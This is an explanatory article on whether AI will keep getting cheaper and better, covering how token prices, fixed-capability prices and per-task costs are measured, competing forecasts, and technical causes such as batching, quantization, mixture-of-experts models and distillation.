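# Will AI Inevitably Get Cheaper and Better?

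## What does the claim that AI will get cheaper and better say?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep getting cheaper and better is a forecast about price and ability, usually made about large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The record behind the forecast is short. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened GPT-3 to the general public in November 2021. Since then, the price of matching GPT-3's performance has fallen steeply, and newer models can do work that it could not. Some people see this as another case of a general rule about technology. Others attribute it to particular causes, such as better chips or competition between sellers, and expect it to last only as long as those causes do. Still others think AI is about to become more expensive. They disagree partly about facts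 and partly because "cheaper" and "better" each stand for several quantities, which do not always move together.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a few letters or a word. Companies that sell access to a model usually quote a price per million tokens, often with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026), Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, equates a million tokens with roughly 750,000 words. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton in 2023 that GPT-4 had trouble writing a 25-word paragraph because it works in tokens, not words, though it wrote very good sonnets.

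Developers train a model by running a very large computation over a body of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but every question adds to the cost of inference. Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026) treats this as the main difference between AI companies and companies like Facebook and Uber, since each extra chatbot user adds a large and continuing computing cost.

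A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. In that 2023 interview, Mollick counted three: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the model behind Google's Bard. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so none of them is still a frontier model.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Those who study prices often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an analysis for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) used MMLU scores of 42 and 83 to represent two levels of ability. Guessing would give a score of about 25. He also warned that such scores can mislead, because the test questions may end up in a model's training data, sometimes on purpose.

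Many frontier models are available only through their developers and the developers' business partners, but anyone may download and run an open-weight model. Many sellers can then compete to serve the same model, and as Watkins points out, no vendor can charge much for what its customers could run on their own hardware.

### What "cheaper" can mean

In a made-up example, a law firm checks contracts with the best model available, which costs $10 per million tokens. Each contract takes 20,000 tokens, so checking one costs 20 cents. A year later the firm switches to a newer model that costs $2 per million tokens, a fifth of the old price. But the newer model works through each contract in many steps and uses 200,000 tokens, ten times as many, so checking a contract now costs 40 cents. The price per task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes, has doubled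 even though the price per token has fallen.

A tenfold rise in tokens is plausible. A chatbot answers a question in one go, while an agent carries out a job in steps. The agent makes a plan, calls on other software, checks its work and tries again, and at every step the model has to process everything it has already read. Watkins cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use between five and thirty times the tokens of an ordinary chatbot exchange. He also cites a study of eight frontier models on programming tasks in which one run of a task could take up to thirty times as many tokens as another. The price of a task can therefore vary widely from run to run, even when it is reported as a single figure.

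Suppose the law firm would have been satisfied with the first year's standard of work, and that by the second year a rival company sells an open-weight model as good as the first-year model for 50 cents per million tokens. That model does the old 20,000-token job for one cent. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a stated level of performance at a given date. In this example, it fell twentyfold in the same year that the firm's own price per task doubled.

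The frontier price is the price of using whichever model is best at the time. If the best model still costs $10 per million tokens in the second year, the frontier price per token has not changed. In practice, on Appenzeller's figures, a model scoring 42 on MMLU cost a thousandth as much in late 2024 as in 2021, while OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

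The total bill also depends on how much the firm uses the model. If the firm likes the results and sends the newer model 3,000 contracts a month instead of 1,000, its monthly spending rises from $200 to $1,200, even though the price per token is lower. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that token prices had fallen while American businesses' total spending on AI was rising, according to the expense-tracking company Ramp.

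All five of these quantities are prices or sums of prices, so they measure what the customer pays, not what the seller spends. In a 2026 Daily Sabah report, Kevin Simback of the startup incubator Delphi Labs describes an era of "subsidized intelligence" in which investors covered part of the bill so that companies could offer AI below its cost. A price can fall because the seller accepts a larger loss, and it can rise even as the computing behind it gets cheaper if the seller decides to start making a profit.

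### What "better" can mean

When people say AI has gotten better, they often mean that the highest score any model has reached on some benchmark, at any price, has gone up. That can happen without any change in what most users get, if the model that set the record is too expensive for them.

A buyer with a set budget cares more about performance at a fixed price than about the price of a fixed level of capability. The two measures are closely related because both track how much capability a given amount of money buys. Some of the evidence that AI has become cheaper is therefore also evidence that it has become better, and counting it twice overstates the progress. The best score achieved by any model is a separate matter, because a developer may reach it by spending more.

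Another measure is reliability in use, meaning how consistently a system does real work properly. Averages are a poor guide to it. Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton about an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave GPT-4 to some consultants at the Boston Consulting Group but not to others. On realistic business tasks, the quality of work was 40% higher with the model. The researchers also designed one task that GPT-4 could not do, and on that task the consultants who used it did worse than those who worked without it, because they accepted its mistakes. Mollick calls this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do the "jagged frontier". The unevenness persisted after GPT-4. In a later conversation that Sana Labs published, he said that coding ability was rising steadily and exponentially, while long-form fiction was still terrible, full of clichés and unable to sustain a plot.

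The phrase "cheaper and better" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the same product improves on both counts, as when a new model outperforms the old one and costs less. It can also mean that existing abilities get cheaper while new ones are sold at the top of the price range. Watkins means the second when he compares AI to cars, where last year's model is cheap and this year's is not.

### Who expects what

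Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the claim its best-known numerical form in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls "about 10x every 12 months". This is a claim about the fixed-capability price. As an illustration, he said the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, that doubling amounts to a fourfold gain, compared with a thousandfold fall in the price of a given level of AI.

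The other two observations in the post concern "better". Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each step up in ability therefore takes a constant multiple of the resources that the last one took, so improving the best models requires spending that grows exponentially. He expected the spending to continue because he thought the economic value of each step grows even faster. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was saying that the industry looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", meaning too cheap to be worth billing by use. In a March 2026 speech that Watkins quotes, he described intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, that people would buy from OpenAI "on a meter".

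Mollick is the person most associated with the saying "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use", as Stanford Seed (2024), a programme for entrepreneurs at Stanford's business school, words it. It is the last of four rules for working with AI in his book *Co-Intelligence*. The rule is advice about planning and doesn't specify how fast or by when AI will improve. On a cautious reading, it requires only that good models stay available at a price people can pay, so that nobody has to go back to a worse one. It could therefore hold even if progress stopped tomorrow. The host of the Stanford programme read much more into it, telling listeners that present-day AI would be "nothing compared to what's coming", perhaps within a year or even a week. Mollick said in the same interview, "We don't know how good AI is going to get."

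Josh Bersin, who writes about business technology, instead predicts in *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* (2026) that what customers pay for AI tools "is going to start to skyrocket", because the technology is extremely expensive to deliver. By his figures, spending on data centres has passed the inflation-adjusted cost of building the entire American highway network. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that the companies behind the models are going to sell shares to the public and will have to raise prices.

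These forecasts contradict Altman's less than they seem to. Bersin means the prices customers will pay for AI tools, while Altman means the price of a level of ability that AI models have already reached. Miessler holds both views in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, expecting the frontier to get more expensive and "everything else" to get cheaper.

### How strong the claim is

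People also disagree about how reliably past progress predicts future progress. A mechanism is an identifiable cause of improvement, such as a better chip, a better algorithm, more computing power or a cut in a seller's profit margin. Trend extrapolation means extending a past rate of change into the future without modelling its causes.

The strongest version of the claim is that AI will inevitably get cheaper and better. On this view, no particular advance is needed, because technology, or at least computing, always finds some way to improve. Battelle (2026), in *AI Can’t Cost This Much (Predictions 2026, #8)*, comes close to this, predicting that the industry will learn to do far more with far less computing. He bases the forecast on precedent ("It's happened over and over again in this industry") rather than on any particular chip or method, though he recalls how Google built its own cheap,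 replaceable servers and points to the money at stake. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known general argument of this kind.

A weaker version of the claim is that AI will probably keep improving, because the trend so far is good evidence of more to come, though it could break. Watkins extrapolates in this way when he writes that older abilities get cheap while new ones stay expensive, and that there is "no clear reason that pattern won't continue". Mollick also treats growth in capability as probable. He sketches four futures for AI and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, considers it unlikely that AI will stay where it is and thinks linear or exponential growth is most likely.

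The conditional version ties the forecast to named mechanisms and holds only while they operate. Appenzeller begins by likening the fall in prices to Moore's law, but he says it is "very hard to predict" whether prices will keep falling at the same rate, and he lists several causes of the fall, among them better chips, smaller models and thinner profit margins. He expects some of these to advance quickly but is less sure about quantization, which means doing a model's arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 multiplies performance at least fourfold, but then only 4 bits are left to cut. He concludes that costs will probably keep falling but that the rate may slow. Altman's post is also conditional. He writes that the consequences he describes follow "If these three observations continue to hold true", but his condition is that the trends persist, and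 he says little about what drives the fall in price.

People who hold different versions of the claim will react differently when one cause of progress fails. Suppose that chips stop improving for five years. Someone who believes progress is inevitable expects engineers to find savings elsewhere and prices to keep falling as before. Someone who thinks progress is merely probable would check how often the trend has survived a similar stall. Someone who holds the conditional version has less reason to expect further declines, and how much less depends on how much of the past decline came from chips.

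## How fast has AI become cheaper, and why do the measurements disagree?

Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on a fixed job would pay about $600 a month a year later at the slowest rate, and just over $1 at the fastest. The studies behind these estimates share much of their data and differ mostly in what they count. Three of the four main studies use prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their sellers, and benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI.

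### List prices

The crudest measure ignores quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of posted token prices, reports that the median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. Its headline figure is a 600-fold fall, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which is also about fourfold a year.

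A median price can overstate how much cheaper AI has become, because it falls whenever enough small, cheap models join the list, even if no seller cuts a price. The comparison of GPT-3 with Gemini understates the decline. Gemini 2.0 Flash does better on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which cost $30, so a buyer in 2025 was getting far more than GPT-3's abilities for the 10 cents. An accurate measure of the decline has to hold performance constant.

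### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

One way to do that is to track the fixed-capability price of a chosen benchmark score. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Whenever a model set a record on a benchmark, they used its score as a threshold. They then listed each later model that matched the score at a new low price, and fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices, which assumes that prices fall at a constant percentage rate. Each price is an average of the input and output prices, weighted three to one. A later summary, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, dates the fall from April 2023 to March 2025.

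The rates ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure is based on just four prices for matching the score that OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Matching it cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and 12 cents in December, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, and the 900-fold rate assumes that the same pace continues for a full year.

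One of the slowest price declines also ends at the 12-cent model, Phi 4. It tracks the price of matching the score of an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a programming test. That price was $3.25 in June 2023, so it fell 27-fold in eighteen months, or about ninefold a year. The other price fell at a hundred times that annual rate because it started higher and its decline was measured over less than half the time.

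Cottier and colleagues saw signs that prices were falling faster over time. When they dropped data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. They were less sure that the fastest declines would persist, and they shared Appenzeller's worry about models trained on the test questions. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, reports a similar pace for programming, equivalent to a 64-fold decline in a year. One of its two benchmarks, Aider Polyglot, has a shorter record and lacks results for many small, cheap models.

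### Counting the tokens too

Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models use so many more tokens that comparing them with others on price per token would be misleading. But many of the strongest models released since late 2024 are reasoning models.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, which they took from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. For the main estimate, they discarded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both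 score and cost, then estimated how the cost of a run with a given score changed over time.

They summarise the result as a five- to tenfold fall in price per year. The estimate is 5.3-fold for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold for the mathematics problems, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For software the estimate is 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 data points and the interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. When they included models that were poor value, the estimates dropped to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold respectively.

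Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons why their rates are so much lower than Cottier's. They count the extra tokens, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and they start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. But prices in Cottier's data fell faster after January 2024 than before, which fits poorly with the last reason. Counting the extra tokens also has a limited effect, at least for non-reasoning models. Cottier and colleagues checked six of their trends both ways, and the largest gap was 400-fold a year per token against 200-fold per test run. The gap could be wider for reasoning models, which only Gundlach and colleagues included. The number of models probably matters a good deal, because a line fitted to four prices can easily come out very steep.

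Both groups found that the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold, or about 41%. A company that uses AI for something an early model could already do may well pay very little by now, but its costs are falling slowly.

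Epoch returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought*, in which Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. They too count tokens, and they look for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the report, lists the five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the three lower tiers of the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, chess puzzles and a set of "mystery game" puzzles.

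Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the fall in price with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In early 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. The score is scaled so that pure guessing counts as zero, so 75% means getting 81.25% of the answers right. Less than 18 months later, according to Pplware, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, much steeper than the average.

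The 13-fold average also combines a fast early decline with a slower later one. In the first quarter after a model reaches a new level of performance, the cost of that level falls 66% on average across the five benchmarks. Two years later, it is falling 32% a quarter. Over a full year, the early rate would cut the cost about 75-fold and the later rate less than fivefold. The slowdown is clear in three of the five benchmarks. The kind of task also matters, but less. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports quarterly falls of 39% to 43% for the games and 50% to 52% for mathematics.

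According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman caution that developers may tune models to the tests, that good scores are not the same as useful work, and that real customers save less because they do not keep switching to the cheapest model. With three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them, they advise against reading their numbers as exact, though they consider it beyond dispute that prices fell very fast. Roodman and Bye say the 13-fold rate has held for the past five years. But the measurements begin in 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes, and the earlier part of the curve comes from extrapolation and outside research.

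### An index for the whole market

To adjust economic output for price changes, government statisticians need a different kind of measure, an index that covers both cheap and expensive models, including the many that aren't the best buy for anyone. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, though only about 500 of those models had the benchmark scores the method requires. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

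The standard tool, a matched-model index, compares each product's price this month with its price last month, then averages the changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way for its consumer price index. Suppose a seller charges $2 per million tokens for a model all year, and in June releases a much better model, also at $2. Neither price has changed, so the index shows no fall, even though anyone who switches gets more for the same money.

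A quality-adjusted index counts the new model as a price cut. The kind Zhu uses, which economists call a hedonic index, needs a single number for each model's capability. Zhu estimated that number from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, with a method from educational testing that takes account of how hard each test is. Ten benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken serve as anchors, which put all the models on one scale. Zhu then fitted an equation of this form:

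log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The number b measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The month effect measures how high or low prices are in a given month for models of equal capability, and the index is the series of month effects. Zhu refitted the equation in overlapping 13-month windows because, on the full set of tests, the premium for capability shrinks over the period.

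The equation uses natural logarithms, so its results are in logs too. A fall of *x* in logs leaves a share of the original price equal to *e* (about 2.718) to the power −*x*. A fall of 0.51, for example, leaves 0.60 of the price, a 40% fall. The log and percentage figures nearly agree for small falls but diverge for large ones. A fall of 0.07 in logs is about 7%, while a 13-fold fall, or 92%, is 2.56 in logs.

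The matched-model index, which follows each model's own price, falls 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The quality-adjusted index falls about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu splits the 0.51 fall into a rise of 0.07 in the average posted price of the models on sale and a fall of 0.58 from their rising capability. So over these eighteen months, AI got cheaper only in the sense that buyers got a better model for roughly the same money.

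The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in February and September 2025. New models drove most of the movement in those months, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and the two small versions of GPT-5 in September. Models already on sale hardly moved the index in either month. From February to December 2025 the index fell 0.81 in logs, or 56%. The estimate for January to July 2026 is a rise of 0.05, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so the index may have fallen modestly or risen considerably. When prices move in steps, the annual rate depends on which steps the period includes. If the period starts one month later, after the February drop, the rate slows from 0.51 to 0.43.

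The capability scores are estimates, and Zhu tried three ways of handling the error in them, which give annual falls of 40%, 53% and 59%. Before running the analysis, Zhu chose the method that gives 40%, which is the most cautious of the three when all the tests are included.

A more serious problem is contamination, the leak of test questions into training data. Zhu could check nine of the ten anchor benchmarks for signs of it by testing whether models released in different years scored better or worse than their general capability would predict. Six showed such signs, though other differences between older and newer models could have produced them. Leaving out those six barely changes the models' ranking, but it shrinks the annual fall to between 29% and 32%, and for two of the three methods the interval then includes zero.

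Removing the six tests can change the measured rate of price decline a lot without changing the ranking, because a price index depends on how far apart the models are and a ranking gives only their order. Without those tests, the models on sale still improve by about as much as before, but the extra price that goes with each step in capability is only about half as large under two of the three methods. Under those two methods, the same improvement therefore counts as about half as much of a price cut.

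Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. Three versions of the estimate gave annual changes in log price of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval included zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the low prices in Epoch's study. These estimates do not show whether the price per task fell, so they do not contradict the 13-fold figure.

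These figures replace those in the paper's first version, which showed prices falling faster, by 52% a year (0.73 in logs). That version included August 2026, the only month whose prices Zhu took from live web pages instead of archived ones. Nearly the whole list of products also changed that month. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median change was zero. Zhu concluded that the apparent drop came from the switch to live pages and ended the period in July, a decision Zhu reports making after seeing the August result.

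### What firms actually pay

All the estimates so far use posted prices, but large customers often pay less. Zhu lists several discounts that posted prices don't include, such as lower rates for text the model has recently processed, for jobs that can wait, and for customers who commit to a certain volume. No public record shows whether these discounts have grown or shrunk, so the prices customers actually pay may have fallen faster or more slowly than posted prices.

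Price changes can also be measured from companies' bills. According to Ramp, the expense-tracking company whose data Axios used, what firms pay for AI fell 41% between March and September 2026. This must be a unit price, since total spending was rising. At the same pace, the fall over a full year would be about 65%.

Zhu's index of list prices was flat for most of those months, but both measurements can be right. Ramp's period runs two months longer, and discounts may have grown. Firms may also have moved routine work from expensive models to cheap ones. That lowers the average price they pay even if no model gets cheaper, and even if they accept somewhat worse answers to save money. A fall in what firms pay is therefore good evidence about their budgets but weaker evidence about the fixed-capability price, unless someone also checks that they are buying the same ability as before.

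### Where the disagreement comes from

The widest gap among the recent estimates is between Zhu's 40% a year and the 92% a year implied by Emberson and Roodman. Little of this gap seems to come from Zhu averaging over the whole market while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell 37% a year, and the lowest price among models above the top-quarter mark fell 57%. The fall was again steeper at higher levels of capability, but still far below 92%.

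Differences in the periods studied don't fully explain the gap either. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, when the threshold studies found some of their fastest falls. Zhu converts this to an annual fall of 0.88 in logs, or 58%. The comparison is rough because the OECD's index covers more than text.

The choice of models seems to matter more. Zhu could calculate a quality-adjusted price index only for 2025 for 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many sellers. The index fell about sevenfold that year, or about 21-fold when weighted by usage. Those rates are similar to those Gundlach and Emberson report, even though the method is close to the one that gives 40% for the whole market. The sample is small and the intervals are wide, but the result suggests that prices fell much faster for the models people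 were using than for all the models on sale.

Some of the remaining gap may come from whether a measurement accounts for the number of tokens used. A newer model that reaches the same score with a shorter answer, or on a lower reasoning setting, makes the task cheaper even if the price per token stays the same. Emberson and Roodman's method captures that saving, but an index of token prices cannot. Nobody has yet measured the size of the saving month by month.

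Altman's claim that prices fall tenfold every year thus fairly describes what a buyer could get by always moving to the cheapest model that passes a fairly demanding test. Prices have fallen more slowly for older abilities and for the average model on sale.

| Choice | Effect on the measured fall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token or per task | Can go either way: reasoning models use more tokens, while newer models may need fewer for the same score | Cottier and colleagues found at most a twofold gap, without reasoning models; Zhu could not establish a fall per task |
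| Cheapest model or whole market | Somewhat faster for the cheapest model if the bar is high | In Zhu's data, 37% to 57% a year for the cheapest model against 40% for the market |
| Newly reached or older ability | Much faster for abilities that are new | Gundlach and colleagues: 31-fold a year in the top score band, 1.7-fold in the bottom one |
| All models or those in heavy use | Faster for the models people use | Zhu's 56 models: sevenfold in 2025, or 21-fold when weighted by use |
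| List price or paid price | Unknown; discounts and switching can make paid prices fall faster | Ramp: down 41% from March to September 2026, while list prices were flat to July |
| Period | Large, because prices fall in steps | Zhu: down 56% from February to December 2025, with no fall from January to July 2026 |
| Contaminated benchmarks | Probably exaggerate the fall | Without six suspect tests, Zhu's range drops from 40–59% a year to 29–32% |

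## What made AI cheaper?

What a buyer pays for a job depends on how many tokens the model uses, how much chip time each token takes, what the chip time costs and how much the seller keeps:

price per task = tokens × chip time per token × cost of chip time ÷ (1 − margin)

The margin here is the gross margin, the share of the price left after the seller pays for the computing. Suppose a job takes 10,000 tokens, and a chip that costs $3 an hour produces 3 million tokens in that hour. The computing costs $1 per million tokens, or one cent for the job, and a seller with a 50% margin charges two cents. Halving the number of tokens, the chip time per token or the chip's hourly cost would halve the price. The seller could also halve the price by giving up the whole margin, but only once.

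### Getting more tokens out of a chip

Better chips are the most familiar cause of falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, better chips alone would take almost nine years to cut costs tenfold, so most of the recent fall must have other causes.

Many of those causes ease the same bottleneck. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them, and the fetching often takes longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in just under a millisecond. But the model generates tokens one at a time, and the rack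 has to read the weights again for each one, so a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds of reading.

Batching spreads that reading over many customers, because the processor can use the weights it has loaded to compute everyone's next token at once. In Epoch's example, each customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For a batch of B customers, moving data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. The chips can do both at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. A batch of 100 customers takes 919 milliseconds, or 9.2 per customer. A batch of 870 takes 1.5 per customer, about a sixth as much. Beyond that point the arithmetic is slower, so adding customers doesn't reduce the time per customer and makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit is about 130 customers.

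Lower precision shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Epoch's example assumes 4 bits per weight, and at 16 bits the same model would fill two terabytes and take four times as long to read. Chips can also do more operations per second on shorter numbers. This is the technique Appenzeller was unsure about, since only 4 bits are left to cut.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by using only part of its network for each token. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, plus some for attention, instead of the two trillion it would take to use every weight. Memory traffic falls much less, because the tokens in a large batch go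 to different experts, so the chips still read nearly every expert.

Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at most moderate and high levels of performance, while ordinary "dense" models offered the best value at low levels. The researchers suspect that an expert needs a minimum size to be useful, which would limit how finely a developer can divide a network. They also caution that the mixture-of-experts models in their data tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of the advantage.

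Attention is the part of a model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the model stores results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Each customer has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the system must read per customer. Kimi K2.6 keeps a compressed cache, which takes about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. Compression requires three or four times as much attention arithmetic, but it reduces memory traffic, and memory bandwidth is scarcer than computing power while the model is writing.

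Long texts are expensive to process even with compression. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million from 128,000-token prompts. An agent with a long history therefore needs far more chip time for each token it writes, and it also uses more tokens.

In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model a pass. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 3 times for writing, but reading the prompt gets no faster, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. The technique raises output only while memory traffic is the bottleneck. A seller whose batches already keep the arithmetic units busy gains little from it, so the savings from batching and speculative decoding do not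 simply multiply.

Better software can also lower costs by bringing chips closer to their rated speed. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and estimated that chips reach about 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. NVIDIA claims that software alone cut the cost of a token on its B200 chip fivefold in two months, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. That figure comes from the chip's manufacturer and covers only one model, and such gains are largest while a chip's software is still immature.

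The gains on an established system look smaller. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, lowered the company's serving costs by 20%, and that a better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. It also reports that distributing requests more evenly "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no figure.

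### Smaller models and fewer tokens

The other way to save is to get the same answer from a smaller model. In an earlier version of their analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of weights in use the most important factor in the cost of serving a model, because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow with it.

Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers to many questions. The small model can often match the large one on the kinds of work those answers cover, and each request costs less, but someone has to build the large model first. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may help explain why prices fall fastest at high levels of performance.

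Developers can also train a small model on more text than would make sense if training were the only cost. Suppose a developer can match a model with one half its size by spending an extra $20 million on training, and the smaller model saves 50 cents per million tokens served. The savings cover the extra training after 40 trillion tokens. Meta's employees used more than that in one month, according to figures Epoch AI cites, though their total of 60 trillion included the text the models read. The same investment would lose money on a model with few users.

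Reasoning models can also become cheaper by writing less before they answer. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so that it takes "a more direct path through a task". The software around a model can lower costs too. OpenAI's agent software cuts off the output of any tool at 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit. It also adds new material only at the end of the conversation, so that it can reuse the stored results for everything earlier.

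Sellers charge less for cached text. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Max Woolf (2026) estimates that cached text accounts for 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lowered its price for cached text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens and kept its main prices the same. By Woolf's estimate, this cut the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%. The saving would be smaller if cached text made up nearly all of the tokens rather than nearly all of the spending, because an output token cost 50 times as much as a cached one before the cut.

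### How much each cause contributed

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of chips, algorithms and competition. They assume that competition among the companies that host an open-weight model keeps its price close to the cost of running it, so they treat the fall in open-weight prices as a measure of technical progress. They divide that fall by the improvement in chips to get the contribution of algorithms, which here means every technical gain apart from hardware. If the prices of closed models fall faster, they attribute the difference to competition, which forces sellers with large margins to accept smaller ones.

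The table shows the results of applying this method to their estimates for the best-value models, both among all models and among open-weight models alone. Each figure is the factor by which prices fell in a year.

| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
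| Chips | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ chips) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first row is the product of the last three. On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on the science questions and 48% on mathematics, while competition accounts for 9% and 37%, respectively.

Gundlach and colleagues describe Rahman's estimate for chips as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given performance, so they calculate with a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The title of Rahman's article instead describes a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which means costs fall by a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, the factor for algorithms rises to about 3.5.

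The method works even if hosts charge more than cost, as long as their percentage markup stays constant. If a host always adds 20% to its costs, its prices fall just as fast as its costs do. But a shrinking markup would look like better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price from any host to limit the effect of hosts that charge extra for speed or reputation. They also left out some price increases on older models, which generally occurred when a cheap host stopped offering the model. Leaving out these increases tends to make the measured fall in prices steeper.

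The competition figure also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical pace. If closed developers found savings that open ones lacked, the method would count those savings as competition. Some evidence supports the competitive explanation. Among models that answer 40% to 60% of the science questions correctly, closed-model prices dropped suddenly at a time when open-weight prices did not. But the 90% intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap on both tests, and a factor of 1.15 could easily be due to chance.

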